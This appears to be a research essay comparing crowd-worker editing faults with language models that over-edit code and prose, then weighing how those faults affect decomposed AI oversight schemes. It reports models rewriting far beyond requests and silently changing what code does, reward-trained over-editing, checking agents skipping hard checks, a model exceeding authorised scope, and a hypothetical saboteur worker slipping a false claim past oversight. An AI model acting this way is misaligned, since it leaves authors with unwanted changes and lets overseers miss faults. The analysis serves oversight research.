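In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), students rebuilt crowdsourcing workflows with language models doing each step. Success varied with the skill a step needed and with how well the workflow's designer understood the model. Three of the projects were versions of Find-Fix-Verify. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues) reports that the students had mixed opinions on whether these versions shortened text better than a single request to the model.

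Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also rebuilt Soylent's shortening tool using GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had to change each stage. In the Find stage, the model sometimes marked phrases that weren't in the text, a mistake that a person selecting words on a screen can't make. It also altered quotations. The researchers added a program to discard marked phrases that didn't match the original, and rewrites that changed a quotation or weren't shorter.

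Soylent's Fix workers could edit, merge or delete text in one task, but the model did better with a separate request for each operation. It tended to give similar answers to repeated requests, so the researchers worded each parallel request differently. In the Verify stage, they had the model vote for options by number to keep it from making up new ones.

They then compared the results with the crowd's edits to the five texts from the original Soylent tests:

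| | Edits to phrases | Edits to whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent's crowd | 42 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 in the same stages | 12 | 36 |

The totals are close, at 54 and 48, but three-quarters of the model's edits covered a whole sentence, compared with fewer than a quarter of the crowd's. Only the crowd introduced grammatical errors. Both left abrupt transitions, as we would expect when nobody edits the paragraph as a whole.

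The comparison shows that the model tended to make larger edits, which may or may not be over-editing. Editing a whole sentence isn't a fault when the request is to make a text shorter, and the researchers had told the model to look for sentences to merge and delete. The stages did restrain the model, which changed more of the text and made the writing more formal when given a single request. When the researchers gave it news articles of more than 500 words and asked only for shorter ones, it returned summaries of about 126 words on average instead of tightened articles. Soylent's crowd, working on different texts, had kept 78% to 90% of the original length.

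### Overcorrection in grammar

Researchers who use models newer than GPT-3.5 to correct grammar still complain that the models change too much, a problem they call "overcorrection". *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes it as a frequent problem that conflicts with how the field scores its systems.

The usual score is called F₀.₅. It combines precision (*P*), which is one minus over-editing, with recall (*R*), which is one minus under-editing:

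F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The formula gives precision more weight, so it penalises over-editing more than under-editing. But a single score is a poor guide to either fault. Ana, who corrected one mistake out of ten and changed nothing else, would score 0.36. Ben, who corrected all ten and made 15 needless changes, would score 0.45. Cleo, who missed six mistakes and made four needless changes, would score highest, at 0.48.

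The score also depends on the answer key. A model that rewrites a sentence to sound natural will look like an over-editor when the key contains only minimal edits.

To reduce unnecessary edits, many researchers ask the model to preserve as much of the source as possible. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) adds a list of error types to that instruction and gives the model many inputs at once, relying on the size of the batch to limit overcorrection. The voting method runs the same sentence through the model several times and keeps only the edits that recur in enough of the results. This is similar to Soylent's rule that two of ten Find workers must mark a phrase, and it should have the same weakness. It removes edits that the model makes only occasionally, but keeps any needless change that the model makes every time.

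Asking a model to avoid both faults at once has worked less well. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) first pushed models to overcorrect, which raised the share of errors they caught. It then gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-Mini an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence, and told them to avoid both unnecessary changes and insufficient edits. The researchers expected this to produce a balanced correction, but it didn't work as they had hoped.

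### Repairing code with a known answer

The clearest measurements come from computer code. Researchers can break one line of a working program and ask a model to repair it. They know exactly what needs fixing, which is much harder to establish for a paragraph of prose.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Half needed a change to only one token (a single word, number or symbol of code). To fix one function with an error in a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

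To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens that separate two versions of a function, as a share of the longer version's length. If *C* is the broken code, *G* the smallest known repair and *M* the model's repair, then

excess = distance(*M*, *C*) − distance(*G*, *C*)

If a function has 100 tokens and needs one changed, a model that changes 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of leading models and settings. Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195, so a typical successful repair changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily.

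Some of those changes might be different but equally good ways to fix the bug. To check, an annotator read 100 of the largest rewrites without knowing which model had written them. Of the rewrites the annotator could judge, 82% contained unnecessary edits.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" after "Fix and complete my function" at the end of the request cut average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of functions repaired by 2.3 percentage points. Excess for GPT-5.5, one of the heaviest over-editors when set to reason at length, fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, because its edits were already small.

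Judges had ranked people's minimal edits to learners' sentences below their fluency edits, but the models lost no marks for editing less. Code differs from prose here, though, because a program that passes its tests gets full marks even if it is awkwardly written.

The instruction left about two-thirds of the excess in place. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort 530 of the largest successful rewrites into overlapping types. About 64% added general checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task afresh instead of repairing the existing solution. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned or what else it affected. The tests missed those changes, much as a skimming author may not notice that a novel has become a movie.

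### Both faults in one test

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured missed repairs as well as needless ones in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They planted one to four separate single-line bugs in each program and told nine models to make minimal edits. The table shows six of the models. Its first two columns, one minus precision and one minus recall, roughly measure over-editing and under-editing.

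| Model | Changed lines that didn't count towards a fix | Bugs not counted as fixed | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 19% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 17% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34% | 23% | 70% |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 45% | 34% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 55% | 29% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60% | 28% | 76% |

Even when the last two models were told to edit minimally, more than half of the lines they changed didn't count towards a fix. The last column doesn't show this, since GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had about twice the share of changed lines that didn't count.

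The first two columns overstate both faults somewhat. A failed attempt at a real bug adds to both columns, although the model was right to change that line and didn't skip the bug. The researchers also removed about a quarter of the original programs because nearly all the models repaired them perfectly.

The second column is especially doubtful for the heaviest rewriters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking produced fully working programs 79% of the time but was credited with fixing only 71% of the bugs. A program with an unfixed bug should fail its tests, so some of the fixes counted as missing must have been there. The scoring matches each bug with the nearest changed lines, and it can miss a fix when the model has rewritten the program from scratch.

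In the table, the two models that changed the fewest unneeded lines also missed the fewest bugs, which doesn't suggest a trade-off between the two faults. But pushing one model to finish more of the job can make it more likely to edit too much. When Chai and colleagues let models try again or work with tools, the models fixed more bugs, but their edits became no more precise and sometimes less so. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in September 2026, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness" but didn't reliably keep to its authorised scope.

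### Long documents and skipped items

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens when a model edits a long document repeatedly. They used real files from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and accounts, and gave the models pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in date order, which should restore the original ledger.

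After ten such pairs, the best of 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81% for similarity to the original. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73%, GPT 5.4 scored 71%, and the 19 models averaged about 50%. Most did far better on Python code, where 17 of the 19 kept the files intact.

Those three models still scored between 94% and 97% after the first pair of edits, so an author who checked only then might not have worried. The errors compounded, as they can among crowd workers, although a single model did all the editing in each case.

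The scores don't separate the two faults. If a recipe comes back with 800 grams of butter instead of 200, the model has made a change nobody asked for. If an entry disappears from the ledger, the model may have skipped it while copying or failed to put it back when merging. Both errors damage material the author expected to keep.

One reason may be that in the main test the models had to write out every file in full, including the parts that didn't need to change, so each edit gave them a chance to alter anything. Soylent's Fix workers could type only in and around one patch. Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models tools for reading and writing files and for running code, which could have allowed small, targeted edits. The models mostly kept writing out whole files, and their scores fell by a further 6 points on average. The researchers describe their set-up as basic and say that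 a better one might do more.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied skipping in isolation, though in a sorting task rather than an editing one. They asked GPT-3.5 to arrange lists of 67 to 100 nouns into categories. When the model sorted a whole list in one request, 84% of the results left out at least one noun. When a program gave the model the nouns one at a time, none were left out. Horton had used the same remedy with people when he posted each sentence of his paper as a separate task. It prevents skipping because the program keeps track of the list, so the model doesn't have to.

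### What training rewards

A language model isn't paid and has no approval rating to lose, so piece rates and fear of rejection can't explain how it edits. The closest equivalent to pay is the score used in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

If repaired code is scored only on whether it works, a rewrite gets the same score as a one-word fix. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *QiMeng-PRepair* by training a model to repair code and rewarding it only for correct results. As training went on, the model repaired more programs, but its edits also got larger. The researchers conclude that it was learning to find correct solutions by making large changes, without first locating the error.

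Zhu and colleagues compared several rewards directly, training a small open model called Qwen3-4B. In their main version, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a successful one scored

0.1 − excess

A repair with an excess of 0.05 would therefore score 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.4 would score −0.3, which is worse than not fixing the bug. On types of bug that the model hadn't seen in training, it repaired 78% of programs, with an average excess of 0.050. When the reward ignored edit size, the model repaired 74%, with an average excess of 0.189.

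This is good evidence that training can cause or reduce over-editing. The same model, trained on the same task, changed nearly four times as much unneeded code when nothing in the score discouraged it. Other results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that restraint is more of a habit than a skill. Training only a small set of added parameters had almost the same effect. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits, and reasoning at length before answering helped only some models.

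Training on examples of minimal repairs gave worse results. The model fixed 93% of programs with familiar types of bug but only 46% of those with new types, because it had learned to undo particular kinds of damage.

All these experiments tested fairly small models on code. The companies behind GPT-5.5 and Claude don't publish full details of how they score their models in training, so nobody outside can say how much of those models' over-editing comes from rewards like these. Applying the same explanation to prose, which has no tests to pass, is also a guess. Companies often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may like visible effort, as they did in Rzeszotarski and Kittur's photo-tagging task. If raters of edited text like it too, training would teach models to change more than the author wants, but none of these experiments tested this.

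### How close is the likeness to human workers?

Models and workers seem most alike in how they respond to incentives and vague requests. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer typos when one typo was enough to guarantee their fee, and the code models wrote bulkier repairs when a working program was enough to earn the reward. Neither reward covered everything the requester cared about. Workers and models also both make smaller edits when the request asks for them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model told only to fix a function behaves as if the author wanted the most robust version. Soylent's workers similarly had to guess whether an author liked triple dashes.

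The comparison is weaker for under-editing. A Lazy Turker who always stopped after one error would fix every bug in a program that had one, but only a quarter of the bugs in a program that had four. The models in the test by Chai and colleagues didn't behave this way. On one of the two main sources of programs, the share of bugs they fixed varied by less than 5% whether there was one bug or four. Results were less steady on the other source, a set of algorithm puzzles, but the bugs there also became harder to fix as their number grew. These models probably missed bugs because they couldn't identify what was wrong, which is also why Soylent's workers missed "GUI". However, four bugs is a short list, and the missing nouns show that a model can omit items from a long one.

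Over-editing by models is also harder to spot than the Eager Beaver's. The worker with the ten adjectives left the choice to the author, who could see at once that the text needed tidying. A model makes the choice itself and returns a finished text, so the author has to compare the two versions to find out what changed. Nieman Lab's phrase about overeager workers "making wholesale changes" fits GPT-5.4's 60 new lines better than it fit Soylent's crowd.

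The largest difference is that several replies from one model tend to vary less than the work of several people. Find-Fix-Verify relies on different people making different mistakes, so five workers who each fail 30% of the time should all fail together only 0.2% of the time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to reword their requests to get varied answers from GPT-3.5. In the extreme case, where a model makes the same mistake in every reply, all five rewrites of a patch will be bad 30% of the time, and voters will have no good version to choose.

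## What do the two behaviours mean for oversight that divides a problem among unsupervised workers?

An AI system might produce a plan or a long report that no single person could check. Some AI safety researchers propose "decomposed oversight", in which an overseer splits the evaluation into small questions, gives each one to a different person or model, and combines the answers. Each worker sees only their own piece, and nobody supervises how they do it. Soylent's Fix workers were in a similar position, so workers who do too little or too much could cause problems here too.

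### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version called "iterated amplification". In one example, a person must choose between two designs for a public transport system. The person's quick judgement may be poor, and it could take ten years to find out how well a design worked. So the person asks copies of an AI model narrower questions, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Those questions are split into smaller ones, for instance about construction and maintenance. The person then weighs the answers and decides.

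The method is also a way to train the model. At first the model answers at random, so the person works without its help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. Its copies can then help the person with slightly harder questions, the model learns from the results, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant for oversight, in which the person and the model's copies together inspect the model whenever training changes it.

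Christiano and colleagues only need the team to do better than one copy working alone, even if it is inefficient. But they also expect to avoid the incentive problems of human organisations, because the copies are "trained exclusively to solve the problem they are given". This assumes that the copies won't behave like Lazy Turkers, which is risky because a model learns whatever its training score rewards, and the score may leave out part of the job. The code-repair models that earned full reward for any working program, for example, learned to make needlessly large repairs.

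Christiano and colleagues could not test this in their experiments. They trained a model on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and used a hand-written program to divide up the questions. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real problems.

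The program did check some of the answers it combined, but impossible answers are easier to catch than poor ones. To measure a route, it queried a copy of the model for the first stop. If the copy gave a point that wasn't connected to the start, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. But it accepted any connected point, even one on a needlessly long route.

### What Ought's judges missed

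In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tried dividing a judgement among people. Its approach, "factored cognition", assumes that people can break a large piece of thinking into small steps that are easier to check.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated every step. If their ratings marked any step as weak, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

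Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full arguments, the best setting for combining their ratings rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought picked that setting after seeing the results. Under another setting, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, so they were right less than 60% of the time.

Ought examined those nine false claims and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the argument, although it contained no evidence that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer had instead welcomed the film's artistic view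 of history.

This resembles under-editing, because the judges approved an argument without noticing what it lacked. But laziness is probably not the main cause, since the judges had to write an explanation for every rating, and Ought also blames the difficulty of the steps in eight of the nine cases. The second expert could not warn them that evidence was missing, because that expert could reply only with quotations.

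Some judges lacked information that they could not have obtained by working harder. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations used the words "kids" and "brats" for the characters, which could mean teenagers or immature adults. Other parts of the review suggested that they were adults, but this evidence was too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

### Checking a report claim by claim

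Suppose an AI system writes a sixty-page report recommending one of the two transport designs, and an overseer sends ten of the report's claims to ten workers. One worker gets the claim that the design would cost £2.1 billion, including thirty years of maintenance, along with the accounts cited for it, and must answer "supported" or "unsupported". The £2.1 billion actually leaves out maintenance.

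A worker who does too little checks only the easy part of the claim. They find "£2.1 billion" in the accounts, stop reading and answer "supported" for the whole claim.

A worker who does too much could go wrong in two ways. They might answer "supported" because they think £2.1 billion is a sensible price for such a project, which is not the question they were asked. Or they might try to help by adding "excluding maintenance" to the claim and marking the new version as supported. The new version is true, but another worker is checking whether this design is cheaper over thirty years, and that comparison relies on the original wording.

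The overseer who combines the answers can see only the last of these faults, and only by comparing the claim with the original. An answer of "Supported" looks the same whether the worker spent an hour or ten seconds on the accounts, and whether or not they answered the right question.

The overseer could ask for more than one word. If workers had to supply separate quotations for the price, the period and maintenance, the first worker would have nothing to quote for maintenance. They might enter something irrelevant, but the overseer could at least catch that. However, someone would have to divide each claim into parts and read the quotations.

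Even perfect workers could miss the report's worst fault. Suppose the route runs through a flood plain and the report never mentions it. All ten claims may be true, and no worker has the job of noticing what the report leaves out. The overseer could add a question about omissions to the list, but a worker would need to know the whole report to answer it.

### How faults add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten sub-answers all being sound, and each worker has a 30% chance of getting theirs wrong. The figure comes from Soylent's 30% rule and isn't a measured rate for oversight questions.

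With one worker per question, the chance that all ten answers are sound is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If three workers answer each question and the majority wins, the chance that one answer is sound rises to

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

The chance for all ten is then 0.784¹⁰, or 8.8%. The table continues the calculation for larger groups.

| Workers per question | One answer is sound | All ten are sound |
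|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 78% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84% | 17% |
| 31 | 99% | 91% |

To be right about nine times in ten, the overseer would need 310 answers to ten questions.

The calculation also assumes that workers fail independently, as Lyons did in analysing computers with three copies of each circuit. If workers tend to avoid the same hard part, adding more of them may not help. Suppose each question has a 30% chance of containing something that every worker skips, and workers make no other mistakes. Any number of workers will then return the same answer, and the chance that all ten answers are sound stays at 2.8%. If only 10% of questions contain such a part, that chance is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, however many workers vote.

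Voting can also make things worse. If a question is so hard that each worker has only a 40% chance of answering it correctly, a majority of three will be right 35% of the time.

McAllister, Sun and Vouk distinguish agreement from correctness in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*. The distinction matters most when there are few possible answers. If workers can say only "supported" or "unsupported", any two who are wrong about the same claim will agree. If they have to name the page where the accounts mention maintenance, two wrong answers are less likely to match.

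The vote counter can make mistakes too. Schulman restates a limit that the mathematician John von Neumann found for computer circuits. If the component that takes the majority of three gives the wrong output at least one time in six, voting cannot reduce the error rate. For example, if workers are wrong 30% of the time and the vote counter is wrong one time in six, the result is wrong 31% of the time. A program can count identical answers almost perfectly, but a person or model may be less reliable at deciding whether three paragraphs say the same thing.

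The 2.8% doesn't apply to every kind of oversight, though, because an overseer who only wants to reject bad reports needs just one worker to spot a problem. Suppose lazy workers miss a false claim 30% of the time but never object to a true one. A report with one false claim then gets past a single worker 30% of the time and past a majority of three 22% of the time. If one objection is enough to reject the report, it gets past all three only 2.7% of the time.

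If one objection is enough to reject a report, overeager workers will cause many sound reports to be rejected. If three workers check each of ten true claims, and each worker has a 10% chance of raising a needless objection, a flawless report will receive at least one objection 96% of the time. The overseer can require more objections before rejecting a report, but then lazy workers let more false claims through. In Ought's best setting, one very sceptical judge was usually enough to get a claim rejected, which kept out nearly all the false claims but also more than half the true ones.

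### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised that a team of workers can fail more often than any one of them. If ten copies of a model each have a 1% chance of failing, and any failure spoils the result, the team fails almost 10% of the time. He proposed "reliability amplification", which replaces each copy with a group of three. The three discuss the problem, each propose an answer, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The group then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

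Two or more of the three will fail only about 0.03% of the time. If each group chose well in every other case, the chance that any of the ten groups failed would drop from almost 10% to 0.3%.

The group's failure rate depends on what happens when one copy fails and the other two are sound. If the group picks a proposal at random, the rate goes back to 1%. To do better, the sound copies must be better than chance at recognising a good answer, a skill Soylent's voters often lacked when they flagged bad rewrites.

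Christiano also points out that open-ended questions may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If sound copies can't see that their different answers are all good, they may be unable to identify the bad one.

Long projects are harder still. Three copies might each have a good plan, but once the group starts on one plan, it relies on the copy that thought of that plan. If that copy fails later, the others may not understand the plan well enough to finish it. Christiano argues that the copies must therefore build a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also assumes that they are about equally capable, because a much more capable copy could mislead the other two.

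The proposal is meant for workers who rarely fail and whose failures don't depend much on the question. If three workers each failed independently 30% of the time, two or more would fail together 22% of the time. The proposal also wouldn't help if all three skipped the maintenance costs, because each would see two colleagues who agreed.

### Summarising whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposed oversight by training the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People wrote and compared summaries at each level to train the model, without having to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each piece of training data would otherwise have cost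 more than fifty times as much.

The best model wrote sensible summaries of whole books, but they were usually worse than people's. Just over 5% scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, as we would expect if errors built up along the way.

A model given one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, summarized it as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model didn't have, makes clear that he wants to dance. A person checking that summary would have had trouble catching the mistake, because Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. The proposal would then have been part of the text used to judge the summary at the next level.

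The model added something false there because it lacked information from outside its piece, which is also why Soylent's workers changed the triple dashes. Division can also cause omissions that are nobody's fault. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details build up a feeling of love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so every worker can be right to leave it out, but the final summary will still miss one of the book's main themes.

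Later models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to divide novels up now. The same difficulty would arise with any material too large for the model or person checking it.

### Teams of language models

Developers now build systems in which several language models, or "agents", share a job. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of seven such systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. In their tests, the systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, using a model to label most of the records.

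Several types resemble doing too little or too much:

| Type of failure | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Checking the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Failing to recognise that the task was finished | 12.4% |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |

The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the tasks attempted. The agents stopped early about half as often as they failed to notice that they had finished. But these failures only loosely match the two behaviours of crowd workers, because an agent that repeats a step may only waste time, and one that disobeys a requirement may have done too much, too little or something else.

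The checking agents behaved most like Lazy Turkers. Even when their instructions asked for thorough checks, many did only the easiest part, like the worker who corrected only "comradeship". They made sure that a program would compile or looked for leftover "TODO" notes. One system produced a chess program that passed such a review but didn't follow the rules of chess.

These systems used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so today's rates may be lower, but studies from 2026 still report similar kinds of failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

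Agents that talk to each other may also share their mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs. In 62% of them, agents kept a wrong view of the problem even after a correction, and in 60% they agreed too soon; a run could have both faults. Because the study covered only failures, these figures don't measure how often discussion goes wrong, but they show a risk in letting subtask workers confer before they vote.

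Sometimes the fault lies with whoever divides the job. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that in two hand-designed systems, failures clustered in the early steps, when a central agent planned the task and assigned the pieces. The effects of a bad plan may not appear until much later, and better workers can't easily repair it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that after small models were trained to work together, the share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 68% to 62%, and the share with a checking or stopping failure fell from 59% to 54%, but the share with a design or specification failure stayed at 88%.

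Dividing a job can still reduce under-work when the pieces don't depend on each other. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), single agents were more likely to stop early on loosely connected tasks, such as research, because material piled up as they worked. On tasks where each step depended on the last, teams were more likely to get stuck, with agents waiting for one another. Dividing the work is therefore probably more useful for checking ten unrelated facts in a report than for checking an argument in which each claim builds on the one before.

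### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for divided work is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, where Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

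Each subtask was a single move. A new copy of GPT-4.1 mini received the overall strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling new copies until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The final solution had no errors.

If a worker is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by *k* votes is

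1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If workers make one error per thousand answers, using one worker per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole solution. Requiring a three-vote lead for each move would cut the chance of even one mistake to about 0.1%. For the ten questions with a 30% fault rate, a six-vote lead would make all ten answers sound 94% of the time, with an average of about 15 workers per question instead of 31. Like the other calculations, this one assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

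Meyerson and colleagues found that mistakes weren't fully independent. Some moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect answers helped most with these shared errors. When the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be by chance.

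The limit on answer length is the closest thing here to a test for Eager Beavers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that an agent doing that much work on one move has probably become confused. The limit works because a move takes few words to describe. It would be less reliable for a question about maintenance costs, where a long answer might come from a confused worker or from the only one who read the accounts.

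The small steps also left nothing for a Lazy Turker to skip, because a worker can't make half a move the way they can check half of a claim about costs. The best lesson for oversight may be to ask questions with only one part, so that workers have no easy part to stop at.

Most oversight questions are much harder to reduce to such steps. For the million-step task, Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy known to work, and every move had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and this task tested only the first. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, they also had agents propose ways to divide the problem and vote on them, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided at all.

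### How far the lessons of crowd editing carry over

Some of Soylent's safeguards should carry over to this kind of oversight. In the transport report, a worker who can answer a question but not rewrite the claim can't change the wording that another worker relies on. Someone who didn't do the original check can compare the quotations with the accounts. And workers who answer before seeing each other's work can't all copy the first person's mistake. These are good reasons to use the safeguards, though Soylent's tests didn't measure how much each one helps.

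It is less clear that the editing itself is a good guide to oversight. An error that an editor misses stays on the page, where the author or a grammar checker can still find it, but a worker who skips half of a check may leave no trace except the word "supported". Errors such as comma splices also have a location, so editing is easier to divide into patches than checking a report for omissions, such as a failure to mention flooding. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because components that work as designed can still cause failures when they interact.

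Soylent's workers also had no reason to care which errors survived. A Lazy Turker leaves whatever takes the most effort to fix, but a worker who wanted a bad plan to succeed would check nine of its ten claims perfectly and approve the false one that mattered. An average fault rate is a poor measure of this danger. The danger is a particular concern when copies of a model help inspect that same model, since they may share its aims as well as its blind spots.

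Defenders of decomposition can reply that small questions also make sabotage harder. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a worker with a narrow job sees less and can influence less, that people can audit its work more easily, and that separate workers have less chance to collude. Smaller, weaker models can also do many of the steps, so the overseer does not have to trust the most capable one. This argument rests on the system's design rather than on test results, since their puzzle gave no agent a reason to cheat.

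They can also reply that better design should reduce many of the faults. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites the failures that Cemri and colleagues found as a reason to add redundancy and consensus instead of waiting for better models. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall goal to one programming system, its success rate rose by 15.6% with the same model. Ought suggested smaller steps and rebuttals in the expert's own words, which would let someone point out missing evidence. It had not yet tested either.

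Their strongest reply is that the alternative may be worse. Realistically, the alternative is one tired person skimming sixty pages, who can also skip the maintenance costs and forget about floods. As Christiano and colleagues say, the team only has to do better than a single worker to be useful.

That standard is reasonable for training, where the model can learn from answers only a little better than its own and improve over many rounds. It is much less reassuring when the overseer has to approve or reject a plan that could do serious harm. A team that beats the tired reader on most reports could still do worse on the few dangerous ones if no worker's question covers the source of the danger.
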